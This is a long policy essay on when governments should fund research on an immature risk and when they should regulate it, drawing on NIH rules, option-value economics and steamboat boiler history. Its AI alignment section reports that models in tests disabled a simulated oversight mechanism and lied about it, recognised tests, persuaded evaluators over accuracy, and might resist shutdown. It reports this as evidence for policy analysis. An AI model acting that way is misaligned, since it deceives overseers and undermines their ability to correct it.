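# When a State Should Fund Research on a Risk and When It Should Regulate

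## Three ways a state can respond to a poorly understood risk

Governments often have to decide what to do about a hazard before anyone understands it well. They can fund research on it, attach safety rules to the research grants they award, or pass a law that binds everyone. They have faced this choice with steam boilers, acid rain, genetic engineering and synthetic chemicals, and now face it with artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose officials suspect that the most advanced AI models may pursue aims nobody gave them, but no expert can tell them how likely this is or how to test for it. They could pay university groups to study the question, require any laboratory that takes a public grant to contain its experiments, or ask parliament for a law covering every company that trains such models. These options would waste very different amounts of money and effort if the suspicion proved wrong,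 and some would fail to reach the people creating the risk if it proved right.

### What each instrument does

Research funding is public money that a state spends to understand or reduce a risk. It places no duty on those who create the risk, so a company whose product worries the government can ignore the resulting papers. The funding relies on the state's power to spend, and ministers can increase, redirect or stop it in the next budget.

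A funding condition is a safety rule that binds only those who take the government's research money, and they can lose the money if they break it. It too rests on the spending power, because an institution agrees to the state's terms when it accepts the money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, has safety guidelines for work with recombined or synthesised DNA. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, they cover every such project at any organisation that receives NIH support for this kind of work, including projects NIH does not pay for. A single funded project therefore brings all such work on a campus under the guidelines, as Florida Atlantic University's *Federal Regulations* tells the university's researchers. The guidelines do not bind a firm that takes no NIH money. If an organisation breaks the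 terms, NIH can suspend or end its award, or require prior approval for all its projects in the field.

Binding regulation imposes a legal duty, backed by penalties, on everyone who carries out an activity, whoever pays for it. It rests on the state's power to make law. For example, Congress passed an act in 2002 to guard against the accidental or deliberate misuse of "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, as NIH's *Public Health Security* explains. Federal regulations govern who may possess, use or transfer these agents, and they still apply to a laboratory that turns down a grant.

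| | Research funding | Funding condition | Binding regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Nobody who creates the risk | Those who take the money, sometimes their whole institution | Everyone who carries out the activity |
| Legal power | Spending | Spending | Lawmaking |
| Speed of change | With each budget or call for proposals | Days to months, by agency notice | Often years |
| Penalty | None for those who create the risk | Suspension or loss of funds | Fines, loss of a licence, prosecution |

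The difference in speed has a legal cause, at least in the United States. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency issuing an ordinary regulation generally has to publish a proposal, let interested people submit data and arguments, and then publish a final rule with its reasons. The Act exempts grants from these steps. NIH's parent department had promised in 1971 to follow them for grants anyway, but the Department of Health and Human Services' *Policy on Adhering to the Text of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) withdrew that promise on 3 March 2025. That June, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), NIH issued new terms, effective immediately, on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. But without these steps, the people affected may lose their chance to object, and a later administration can drop a good condition as fast as an earlier one imposed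 it.

Some binding regulations are also a way to study a risk. An evidence-producing rule is a legal duty to test, report or disclose, which adds to knowledge about a risk without yet limiting the activity. For example, a company might have to test a product and hand over the result, but could still sell the product whatever the result. Such rules matter most where the people who create the risk also hold the evidence, because a research grant cannot compel them to disclose it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI web assistant that sometimes produced threats against its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft never published an account of the technical and institutional choices behind this behaviour.

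Casper and his co-authors were answering a popular argument for delay. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. Casper and his co-authors reply that postponing a transparency rule for lack of evidence removes one way of getting that evidence. The expert group that Newsom then asked for advice took a compatible view. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended several forms of "evidence-generating policy". Rishi Bommasani had earlier co-written an article asking for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy, so the two camps may disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. They differ over how much a duty to disclose commits anyone to. It commits a government to far less than a ban does, so it should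 need less proof. But it still costs companies money, and it yields little if nobody has worked out what they should measure.

### Immature risks, and the case of AI alignment

A risk is immature when nobody yet knows how likely it is, how it does harm or how to remedy it, or when no accepted test for it exists. A new technology does not always bring immature risks. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that a novel process may emit only familiar pollutants, whose effects regulators already understand: "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". An old technology can also pose an immature risk. Cars had been on the road for decades before Arie Haagen-Smit showed, around 1950, how their exhaust turns into smog.

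The kind of knowledge that is missing matters in practice. Engineers understand how radiation injures people, but severe reactor accidents are so rare and complex that their odds are hard to calculate, so governments and operators built in layers of redundant protection. Before physicists collided heavy nuclei at new accelerators on Long Island and near Geneva, experts disagreed about whether a risk existed at all. A few thought the possibility of a runaway reaction that would destroy the planet deserved serious assessment, while others called it impossible. In other cases the missing piece is an accepted test, and without one a legislature can write a duty but inspectors can't tell who has met it.

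AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It arises because engineers train modern AI models instead of writing them line by line. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model scores well on some objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, but the score captures only part of what the engineers want. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide, describes two ways training can fail. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback on answers made models better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. Second, a model may learn a behavior that matches the intended one only under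 training conditions. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Missing a coin does no harm, but more capable systems might pursue a mistaken goal by concealing what they do or by resisting shutdown. When researchers gave models a goal in laboratory tests and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. Researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Some experts find a catastrophic loss of control implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome. Bengio and colleagues call alignment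 "an open scientific problem". By the definition above, the risk of misalignment is about as immature as a risk can be, because experts dispute its probability, nobody has a proven remedy, and the tests are unreliable. Small experiments have given researchers a rough account of the mechanism, but they cannot use it to predict when a large model will go wrong.

### Why waiting is not a neutral choice

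A government that waits can learn more about a risk, but David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that its power to act declines over the same years. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his statement of this problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma. Early on, when society can still control a technology, people know too little about its harms to justify doing so, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

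Parson explains that both halves have the same cause. The effects of a technology show only after companies have built it into products and people have arranged their lives around it. That process also creates firms, workers and customers who want things to stay as they are. Collingridge called this entrenchment. A more common term now is lock-in, the point after which a technology, or a rule about it, has become very hard to change.

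History shows that some technologies can be controlled, which the argument, taken literally, would rule out. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) traces the argument to separate assumptions about timing, knowledge and power, any of which can fail. Regulators cleaned up cars even after millions of dirty ones were on the road, because the pollutants were measurable and the case for control grew with the traffic. Civil aviation has become extremely safe, even though its worst failures are hard to predict, because a modest number of competent organisations run it and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules. Parson thinks the dilemma is much more severe for what he calls weakly defined technologies, including AI. One name covers so many capabilities that a rule may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones, or developers may get around a fixed boundary with a small change of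 method. Something like this has since happened. Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and developers have learned to gain capability by using computing power later, while the model works on an answer.

Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to fix. He treated long lead times, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs that a technology would be hard to correct. The AI industry shows at least some of these signs, since developers have announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. His advice is easier to apply to the rules than to the technology, because a legislature can choose a duty that is cheap to comply with and simple to repeal, and can set a date for reviewing it.

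Bengio and colleagues restate the problem for AI as the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. This version makes explicit that a bad rule, like a bad technology, can become hard to remove. The timetable is also much tighter, because the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

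There is a further difference, and it seems to me the more troubling one for alignment.

More capable AI models may be harder to test, because they are better at recognising tests and exploiting loopholes in the scoring. A government that waits could therefore know less about the models in use than it knew about their predecessors, whereas in Collingridge's account knowledge grows with time. Waiting is worthwhile only if someone does the research in the meantime and the findings could change the decision. Economists call this benefit the value of information, meaning how much better a decision is expected to turn out if a study is done first.

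Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI mean little because no past data exist to calibrate them. Casper and colleagues respond with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. The example shows that a clean record is weak evidence about rare and severe failures, but it does not help a government decide which precaution is worth the burden it imposes.

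### Combining the instruments, and in what order

Governments seldom rely on one instrument. An American biologist with an NIH grant, for example, may have to follow both NIH's safety terms and the select-agent regulations. According to Florida Atlantic University, some local ordinances and state or federal rules require institutions to follow the NIH guidelines whether or not they take NIH money. Such rules turn a funding condition into law. In AI, the United Kingdom has a public institute that tests advanced models and funds research on them, while a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the industry's voluntary safety practices into law.

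The combinations make sense because each instrument supplies something another lacks. Research can produce the test needed to enforce a law. A reporting duty can give researchers data that companies would otherwise keep to themselves, and a funding condition lets a government try out a safety procedure on a limited group. Funding conditions are weaker for AI than they were for biology. According to Parson, they work best where the research itself creates the danger, since public agencies pay for much of that research and the scientists involved form small, close networks. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a leading system and do not depend on research grants, so a safety condition on grants would bind a university group that studies misalignment but not the company whose model prompted the study.

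The order of research and regulation matters because early choices narrow later ones. Bommasani and colleagues draw this lesson from the history of the internet, where early decisions about design and governance shaped later development. A law that demanded proof of alignment before anyone had a sound test would reward companies for producing whatever paperwork the regulator accepted, and that paperwork could still be required after it stopped being useful. Research funded after early choices are locked in produces knowledge that few people can still use.

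A state can still sensibly introduce rules before the research is finished. Casper and his co-authors would start with duties to document and disclose. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that, by default, regulators review their rules for any emerging technology at intervals and update them as they learn. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies set triggers in advance, so that a particular capability or pattern of incidents automatically brings stricter controls. Parson would go further and accept controls before anyone knows their ideal form, provided that regulators can tighten or loosen them later. He concedes that this would shift authority from elected legislatures to technical experts, and that regulated companies would have reason to ask how they could appeal.

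## When waiting for research is worth its cost

A study is worth waiting for when the mistakes it prevents would do more harm than the risk does while the study runs. A short formula expresses this comparison, and it is easiest to derive for an ordinary hazard.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a solvent that many factories use may be poisoning groundwater. Let p be the chance that it is dangerous, and L the harm it will do if it is and nobody acts. A ban would prevent that harm at a cost of C, mostly because factories would have to buy more expensive substitutes. A study that settles whether the solvent is dangerous costs R. Factories keep using the solvent during the study, so if it is dangerous, a share d of the harm happens or becomes unavoidable before the results arrive.

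An immediate ban costs C whether or not the danger is real. Never banning the solvent costs pL on average. If the government studies first and bans the solvent only if it proves toxic, it pays R for certain, and with probability p society also suffers the early harm dL and pays for the ban. The expected cost of studying first is

R + p(dL + C)

which is lower than the cost of an immediate ban when

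d < ((1 − p)C − R) / (pL).

The top of the fraction is the money that waiting is expected to save, because the solvent is harmless with probability 1 − p, in which case a ban would be wasted. The bottom is the harm at stake. The formula also assumes that (1 − d)L, the harm still avoidable after the study, exceeds C. Otherwise, a ban after the study would not prevent enough harm to justify its cost, even if the solvent proved toxic.

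Suppose L is $100 million, C is $30 million and the study is free. If p is 0.5, doing nothing costs $50 million on average and a ban costs $30 million, so a government choosing between them would ban. Studying first costs $(15 + 50d) million on average, so it beats a ban only if d is below 0.3. If p is 0.2, doing nothing costs only $20 million on average, so a government without a study would do nothing. Studying first then costs $(6 + 20d) million, which beats doing nothing if d is below 0.7. The limit on d is higher in this case because the harm during the study would have happened anyway.

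With d fixed at 0.1, the costs in millions of dollars are as follows.

| Chance the danger is real | Never ban | Ban now | Study first | Most the study is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 30 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 30 | 32 | 0 |

The last column shows the value of information minus the harm done by the delay. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that a study isn't worth funding if it costs more than its information is worth. Here the value peaks at p = 0.3, where a ban and inaction cost the same and the government has the least reason to prefer one over the other. At p = 0.8, the government should ban the solvent without waiting, because the study would probably confirm what it already suspects.

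### Studies that miss the danger, and rules that miss their target

Real studies are sometimes wrong. Let b be the chance that a study finds nothing although the danger is real. In that case the government imposes no ban and society bears all of L. At even odds and with d at 0.1, studying first costs 20 + 30b million dollars, which exceeds the $30 million cost of an immediate ban once b is above one third. False alarms matter less in this example. If a study wrongly finds that a harmless solvent is dangerous, society bears the cost of a needless ban, but studying first is still cheaper than an immediate ban unless harmless solvents fail the study more than two thirds of the time.

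It is easy to put too much trust in a clean result from a weak study. Suppose a solvent has a one in two chance of being toxic, and the study misses a third of real dangers. If the solvent passes, it still has a one in four chance of being toxic. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* argues that delay gains nothing if further research cannot resolve the ignorance. In AI alignment, the share of real dangers that tests miss may already be high, and it may rise as models get better at recognising tests.

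The formula favours early rules in one respect, because it treats a ban as fully effective. When nobody knows what causes a harm, an early rule may fail to prevent most of it. Suppose a rule written today would stop only 60 per cent of the harm, while one written after the study would stop all the harm that was still avoidable. At even odds that the danger is real, the early rule costs $30 million and leaves $20 million of expected harm, which makes it no better than doing nothing. Waiting is then the better choice for any d below 0.7, compared with 0.3 when the early rule worked perfectly. For a risk with no proven remedy, doubt about whether an early rule would work is a stronger argument for research than doubt about whether the danger exists.

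### Option value

Economists developed the theory behind this calculation for irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower the net benefit of a damaging activity, so an efficient policy will generally restrict it somewhat. Suppose a state can flood a valley for a reservoir now or later. Flooding it now yields 10 immediately. In the next period, the reservoir is equally likely to yield another 50 or, if the lost valley turns out to have been valuable, to cost 40.

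On average the later outcome is worth 5, so flooding now is worth 15, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve it. But suppose the state will know by the next period which outcome is coming. If it waits, it gives up the first 10, floods the valley only if the news is good, and can expect half of 50, or 25, which is 10 more than flooding now. The ordinary analysis went wrong because it averaged the later outcomes and ignored the state's option to decide after learning which one is coming.

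Option value, which this literature calls quasi-option value, is the difference between what waiting is worth to a planner who expects to learn and what it is worth to one who does not. In the valley, it is 25 minus 5, or 20. A planner who has ignored learning can correct the calculation by subtracting 20 from the value of flooding now, as a tax would. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives the complete rule, which is to go ahead now only if the project's ordinary net value exceeds the option value plus the value of postponing the project and learning nothing. The ordinary net value of flooding the valley now is 15, which is less than 20 plus 5, so the state should wait.

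Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that option value differs from the value of information. Without the information about the valley, the state would have built the reservoir and expected 15. It expects 25 with the information, which is therefore worth only 10.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion from plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who use averages choose irreversible projects too often, even if they don't dislike risk. Both results still allow some irreversible projects. If flooding the valley yielded more than 20 in the first period, the state should flood it at once, and Fisher and Hanemann stress that the original argument allowed for this.

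### Irreversibility on both sides

Early regulation can cause permanent losses as well as prevent them. A ban would preserve the valley that a polluter would destroy, but factories that scrap working machines to comply with a ban do not get them back if it turns out to be unnecessary. A legal threat can also discourage inventions without anyone later knowing what was lost. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on implants fell by 35 per cent after it appeared that product liability might be extended.

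Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, compares the two kinds of loss using an example. A policy costing $2 billion would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year of a long-lasting pollutant. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years researchers will know whether each ton will do $10 or $30 of damage a year from then on, with equal odds. Under an ordinary analysis, adopting the policy today brings a net gain of $500 million. Waiting ten years and then acting only if the damage is high brings $87 million more, because it may avoid the $2 billion cost entirely.

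That result depends on how fast the pollutant disappears, which Pindyck put at 2 per cent a year. If only 1 per cent disappears each year, the damage is harder to reverse, and acting now is better by $162 million. Widening the spread of possible damage to either nothing or $40 per ton leaves the average unchanged but increases the advantage of waiting to $506 million. This is because adopting the policy now would be a bigger mistake if the damage proved to be zero, while if it proved to be $40, the government would act in ten years anyway.

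This second result may not hold for every hazard, because Pindyck's calculation assumes that damage rises linearly with the stock of pollution. In *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (2006), he considers damage that stays slight until some unknown threshold and then becomes nearly catastrophic. Such thresholds favour earlier and stronger action, but he knows of no simple formula for how much. The economist Charles Sims writes that economic irreversibility, meaning sunk costs and political inflexibility, is often larger than environmental irreversibility, but he treats the question as open when policy can still avoid a tipping point.

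Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, objects that "irreversible" is poorly defined, because time runs one way and every loss is in some sense permanent. When deciding whether to wait, it helps to ask how much of each loss money or effort could later restore. Suppose the solvent is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and the government bans it, runs the free study during the ban, and lifts the ban if the solvent proves harmless. If lifting the ban recovers half of the $30 million, the expected cost of banning first falls to $22.5 million, and studying first is better only if d is below 0.15. If lifting the ban recovered the full $30 million, studying first would not be worth any added harm. A rule therefore needs less evidence when more of its cost can be recovered, provided that people can still learn about the danger while the rule is in force.

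### When the prospect of learning argues for less caution

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) compares two imaginary societies to study whether expecting better science should itself make a society more careful today. Both consume a good whose harm accumulates, as greenhouse gases do, and both start with the same beliefs about how bad the harm might be. One society will learn more before it decides how much to consume later, while the other will learn nothing.

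A society that expects better information will be able to consume more later if the news is good, which makes the future look richer and weakens the reason to consume less now. But its future consumption will also vary more with the news, and people who dislike that uncertainty may prepare for it by limiting accumulated harm. Either effect can be larger.

Which of them is stronger depends on two features of people's preferences. If v is the value they place on consumption, risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much they dislike uncertain outcomes. Prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly they save in response to an uncertain future. When nothing is irreversible, the prospect of learning justifies more caution now only if P is greater than 2A. This condition is also sufficient for small risks, for risks with two possible outcomes, and for one standard family of preferences. Outside these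 cases, the answer can change with the details of the risk.

A common simplification describes attitudes to risk with a single number, relative risk aversion. Under this simplification, the condition holds only when that number is below 1. Published estimates range from 0.1 to 100, so the direction of the effect is unsettled. In a numerical example with relative risk aversion at 0.5, going from no information to the most informative study considered cut early consumption from 10 to 4, and to below 2 when society could not remove the accumulated harm. With relative risk aversion at 2, more information raised early consumption. When the harm was irreversible, the two motives conflicted, and extra information slightly reduced consumption at some levels and raised it at others.

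A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, finds that the case for preserving flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later.

Given these results, a government cannot conclude from "we will know more in five years" that it should be stricter or more relaxed today, although such inferences are common. The results concern only the effect of expecting to learn. A danger can be grave enough to justify a rule whether that effect favors stricter or looser regulation.

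### When people learn about a harm only through use

So far the study has been separate from the activity. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. In dependent learning, only the activity itself produces the information. For example, a company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off California. Finding out whether a forest holds medicinal plants is independent learning, because biologists can do it without felling the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental questions were of this second kind.

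Gans argues that AI may often resemble the oil field, which changes the case for delay. In his model, a regulator chooses how widely people may use a technology in each of two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance that harm appears in the first period equals the share of possible users who have adopted it. The regulator therefore learns nothing under a ban and more as adoption rises, until full adoption settles whether the technology is harmful. Suppose the regulator initially thinks there is an even chance that a technology is harmful. If half of the possible users adopt it and no harm appears, the regulator should lower its estimate of that chance to one in three.

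Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which tests can find the harm before anyone adopts the technology. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman had assumed something close to lab learning when they recommended slower adoption of AI. The table shows how much the assumption matters by applying Gans's equations to a technology that yields a benefit of 10 per period at full use and, if harmful, damage of 25, with no discounting of the future. Each entry is the best level of adoption in the first period.

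| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible | Perfect laboratory test, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Full | Full | About 78% | None |
| 0.42 | None | Full | About 46% | None |
| 0.50 | None | Full | None | None |

If the regulator can withdraw the technology, it should allow full use even at even odds. It expects to lose 2.5 in the first period, but it then has a one in two chance of a safe technology worth 10 in the second. If it cannot withdraw the technology, its choice depends on how likely it thinks the technology is to be unsafe. At a probability of 0.30, it should hold back some adoption that it would otherwise have allowed. At 0.42, it should permit some that it would otherwise have refused, because a trial might bring good news. At even odds, no trial is worth the risk. If a laboratory can give a perfect answer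 about a technology that cannot be withdrawn, the regulator should wait for it in all three rows. It need not wait for a laboratory test of a reversible technology, because it can still withdraw the technology after early adoption.

The model counts against a ban only if using the technology is the way to learn about its risks. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well when the process being tested behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as with drugs, and less well when the harm depends on how people respond. In AI alignment, researchers have found some failures through experiments, while Bing Chat's threats came to light after its release. The assumption that detection rises in proportion to use is also doubtful. If the first few thousand users would reveal most faults, a small trial would teach nearly as much as a general release and put far fewer people at risk. Fisher and Hanemann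 had already warned that when learning comes from development itself, policy depends on how quickly the returns from further development diminish.

Gans wrote the model with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks in mind, and he separates these from fears of catastrophe. In all of his cases, society can still act in the second period on what it has learned. A failure that disabled the people meant to respond would be worse than his irreversible case, in which adoption continues but the regulator can still stop it from spreading.

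*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares legal instruments in a model with two competing technologies, either of which may prove harmful once people use it. Liability, which makes companies pay for harm after it occurs, does at least as well as a tax on a technology already shown to be harmful. The tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on research does worst. Liability makes companies weigh harms they only suspect, whereas the tax starts only once there is evidence of harm. But companies cannot pay more than they have, so liability gives them less incentive to avoid harm when the harm is large.

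The ranking also depends on an assumption about the size of the harm. Gans mostly considers harm that outweighs the benefits of an early version of a technology but not those of an improved version, so continued research can make the technology worth having. If the harm would outweigh even the improved version's benefits, the case for a ban becomes stronger. If laboratories can detect the harm, this is again a reason for caution and for putting research first. Gans leaves irreversible adoption in this second model to future work, so the ranking is a poor guide to irreversible harms.

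### Disagreement over p and d

The state has to estimate p and d before it can use this arithmetic, and experts may disagree about them. Two toxicologists might agree that d is 0.1 and on everything else about the solvent except p. The one who puts p at 0.05 should advise the state to pay up to $3 million for a study, and the one who puts p at 0.8 should advise it to ban the solvent today. For a familiar pollutant, past cases might narrow their disagreement. A new technology has no such record, and the experts may not agree on which result would change their minds.

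A larger potential harm makes the problem worse. If L were $10 billion instead of $100 million, waiting at even odds would be worthwhile only if d were below 0.003, and nobody can estimate the effects of a few years' delay that precisely. If p were 0.01, the limit would rise back to about 0.3. So for a possible catastrophe, the choice between studying and regulating can depend almost entirely on a probability that experts have no agreed way to measure.

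The value of d is no easier to establish, because it depends on what other people do during the study. Lock-in raises d, for instance when companies build more factories that use the solvent. In a long study, such as the American one on acid rain, d keeps growing for years. With AI, experts disagree about how much time is left before a mistake could no longer be corrected. The people with the most at stake also have reasons to bias their estimates. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, note that interested parties may exploit a lack of evidence, and that politicians can misuse precaution for demagogy or protectionism.

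A government can sometimes act without settling these disputes, because it only needs to know whether d is above or below the threshold. With the solvent at even odds, an official who puts d at 0.05 and one who puts it at 0.25 differ by a factor of five, but both should wait for the study. A third official who puts d at 0.35 is much closer to the second, but should ban the solvent now.

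## Funding research and holding back rules: boilers, acid rain and tobacco

The best argument for funding research and holding back rules until it is finished is that an early rule may regulate the wrong thing. In the solvent example everyone knew what to ban, but a real legislature may suspect the wrong chemical. Once it has acted, officials may treat the problem as solved. Research also produces the experts and tests that a later regulator will need. The United States tried this approach with steamboat boilers in the 1830s and with acid rain in the 1980s. In the decades between, American tobacco companies used the same argument to hold off rules on cigarettes.

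### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats opened the American interior to trade in the early nineteenth century, but their boilers often exploded. In 1824 the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour and killed 13 people. The House of Representatives considered banning high-pressure boilers, but its members ran out of time and had almost no information about engines on which to base a ban. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, point out that up to 1832 low-pressure boilers had caused more injuries than high-pressure ones. Their count does not adjust for how many boats used each type, so it does not show that high pressure was safer. But a ban would have removed the light, powerful engines that boats needed on the Mississippi and the Ohio, where a boat short of power could be swept onto the rocks.

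The research began outside government. The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society of craftsmen, manufacturers and scientists, offered a medal in 1827 for a way of making boilers safer, but nobody won it. In May 1830 the Institute set up a committee on explosions, but it had spent so much on waterpower experiments that the committee planned only to send out questionnaires. That February the *Helen McGregor* had exploded near Memphis, killing perhaps 60 people, and the House had asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. Invention and Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how steamboat owners turned away Ingham's two investigators, telling them that explosions were none of the government's business. In August Ingham read about the Institute's committee in a newspaper and offered it money. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy at the University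 of Pennsylvania, drew up a list of experiments costing about $1,500, and Ingham approved it. Historians generally count this as the first federal grant for scientific research.

Bache's group built a small glass boiler, to watch the water inside, and a larger iron one. They found that pumping water into an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, and that adding more lowered it further. Many engineers had believed that the water flashed into steam and burst the boiler. The group also disproved a theory that water in the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then ignited. In a quarry outside the city they burst boilers by raising the pressure slowly, although western steamboat men thought that only a sudden rise was dangerous. The historian John Burke reports that they also found that the taps engineers opened to judge the water level gave false readings, and that a glass tube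 was much more reliable if kept clean (*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*, 1966, quoted in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*).

One result supports the case for research particularly well. French law required steamboat boilers to carry a piece of soft alloy that would melt and give warning if the boiler got too hot. Bache's group found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy, making it less reliable. An American legislature that copied the French rule in 1830 would therefore have required a flawed device.

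The Institute sent its reports to the House in 1836 and 1837, along with proposals for inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. Congress showed little interest. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) lists the obstacles as opposition from steamboat owners, disagreement about the causes of explosions and, most seriously, doubt about whether the Constitution let Congress interfere with private property. Experiments could resolve only the disagreement about causes. The Senate passed a bill in January 1838, but the House did not act until April, when the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people.

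The Act of 1838 was weak. Local federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine each boiler twice a year, but the law gave them no criteria for passing or failing one. Their only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner, so many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The Act also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because owners often had too little money to pay damages, a limit on liability that also appears in Gans's model.

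The findings also failed to reach the people who ran the boilers. The Institute published its report in its own journal but printed only 500 separate copies, and engineers were still arguing about the causes of explosions ten years later. In 1849 the Patent Office issued 10,000 copies of a new study with long extracts from the Institute's work. But wider distribution did not ensure that engineers would read about explosions. A boy offered the engineer of the *Knoxville* a pamphlet on the subject the day the boat blew up at New Orleans in December 1850. The engineer told him that he understood his business and had no use for such books, according to a captain whose account appears in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008).

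Congress passed a much stronger law in 1852. It set up a federal inspection service whose officers had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level. The inspectors licensed engineers and could order repairs at any time. The law also required that boilers have an adequate water supply and a safety valve locked against tampering.

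The averages below use the annual figures that Langlois and colleagues compiled for the western rivers. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1837, before the first Act | 35 | 272 |
| 1839–1852, after the first Act | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860, after the second Act | 2 | 28 |

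A single terrible year, 1830, raises the first death rate, which would otherwise be about 200. The rates had been dropping since the 1820s, so the fall after 1838 does not by itself show that the first Act worked. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, they found no effect of the 1838 Act and a clear effect of the 1852 Act. In 1853 there were 2.2 explosions per billion person-miles, compared with the 9.5 predicted from the earlier trend. By 1860 the rate was still 2.2, but the trend alone would have brought it down to 3.7.

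A new pump that came into wide use just before 1852 may deserve some of the credit. It kept water flowing to the boiler while a boat stood at the dock, where most explosions happened. Bernhardt is more sceptical about the inspectors. He cites an earlier thesis by Denault, one of the three economists, which argues that nobody can show the inspectors reduced the rate of deaths and injuries. He also notes that they often tolerated pressures above the legal limit. Fatal explosions continued. According to *Inspectors of Steamboats*, published in Scientific American in February 1858, the *Col. Crossman* had just exploded with 200 passengers aboard, and 25 of them were believed dead.

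Burke described an unregulated industry that was failing until public anger and scientific advice forced the government to step in. Langlois and colleagues reply that steamboats were already getting safer, largely through small improvements by craftsmen, and that federal research may have done more for safety than federal inspection. This last claim is a conjecture because their statistical model does not measure research. The small number of copies of the research printed in the 1830s also counts against it.

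The experiments also contributed less to the stronger law than one might expect. In 1817 a panel advising the city of Philadelphia had recommended testing boilers much as gunmakers tested barrels, and fitting each with two safety valves, one of them locked. (Bernhardt dates the panel to 1824.) The 1852 Act required a pressure test and a locked valve. A pressure test can expose a weak boiler whichever theory of explosions is right, so Congress could have required one in the 1820s without settling the scientific dispute.

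Langlois and colleagues' figures imply that about 1,970 people died in explosions on the western rivers from 1837 to 1852, after the Institute had reported on boilers. An earlier law would have saved only some of them. Still, most of the harm from delay came after the research had ended, so counting only the harm during the study would have left most of it out.

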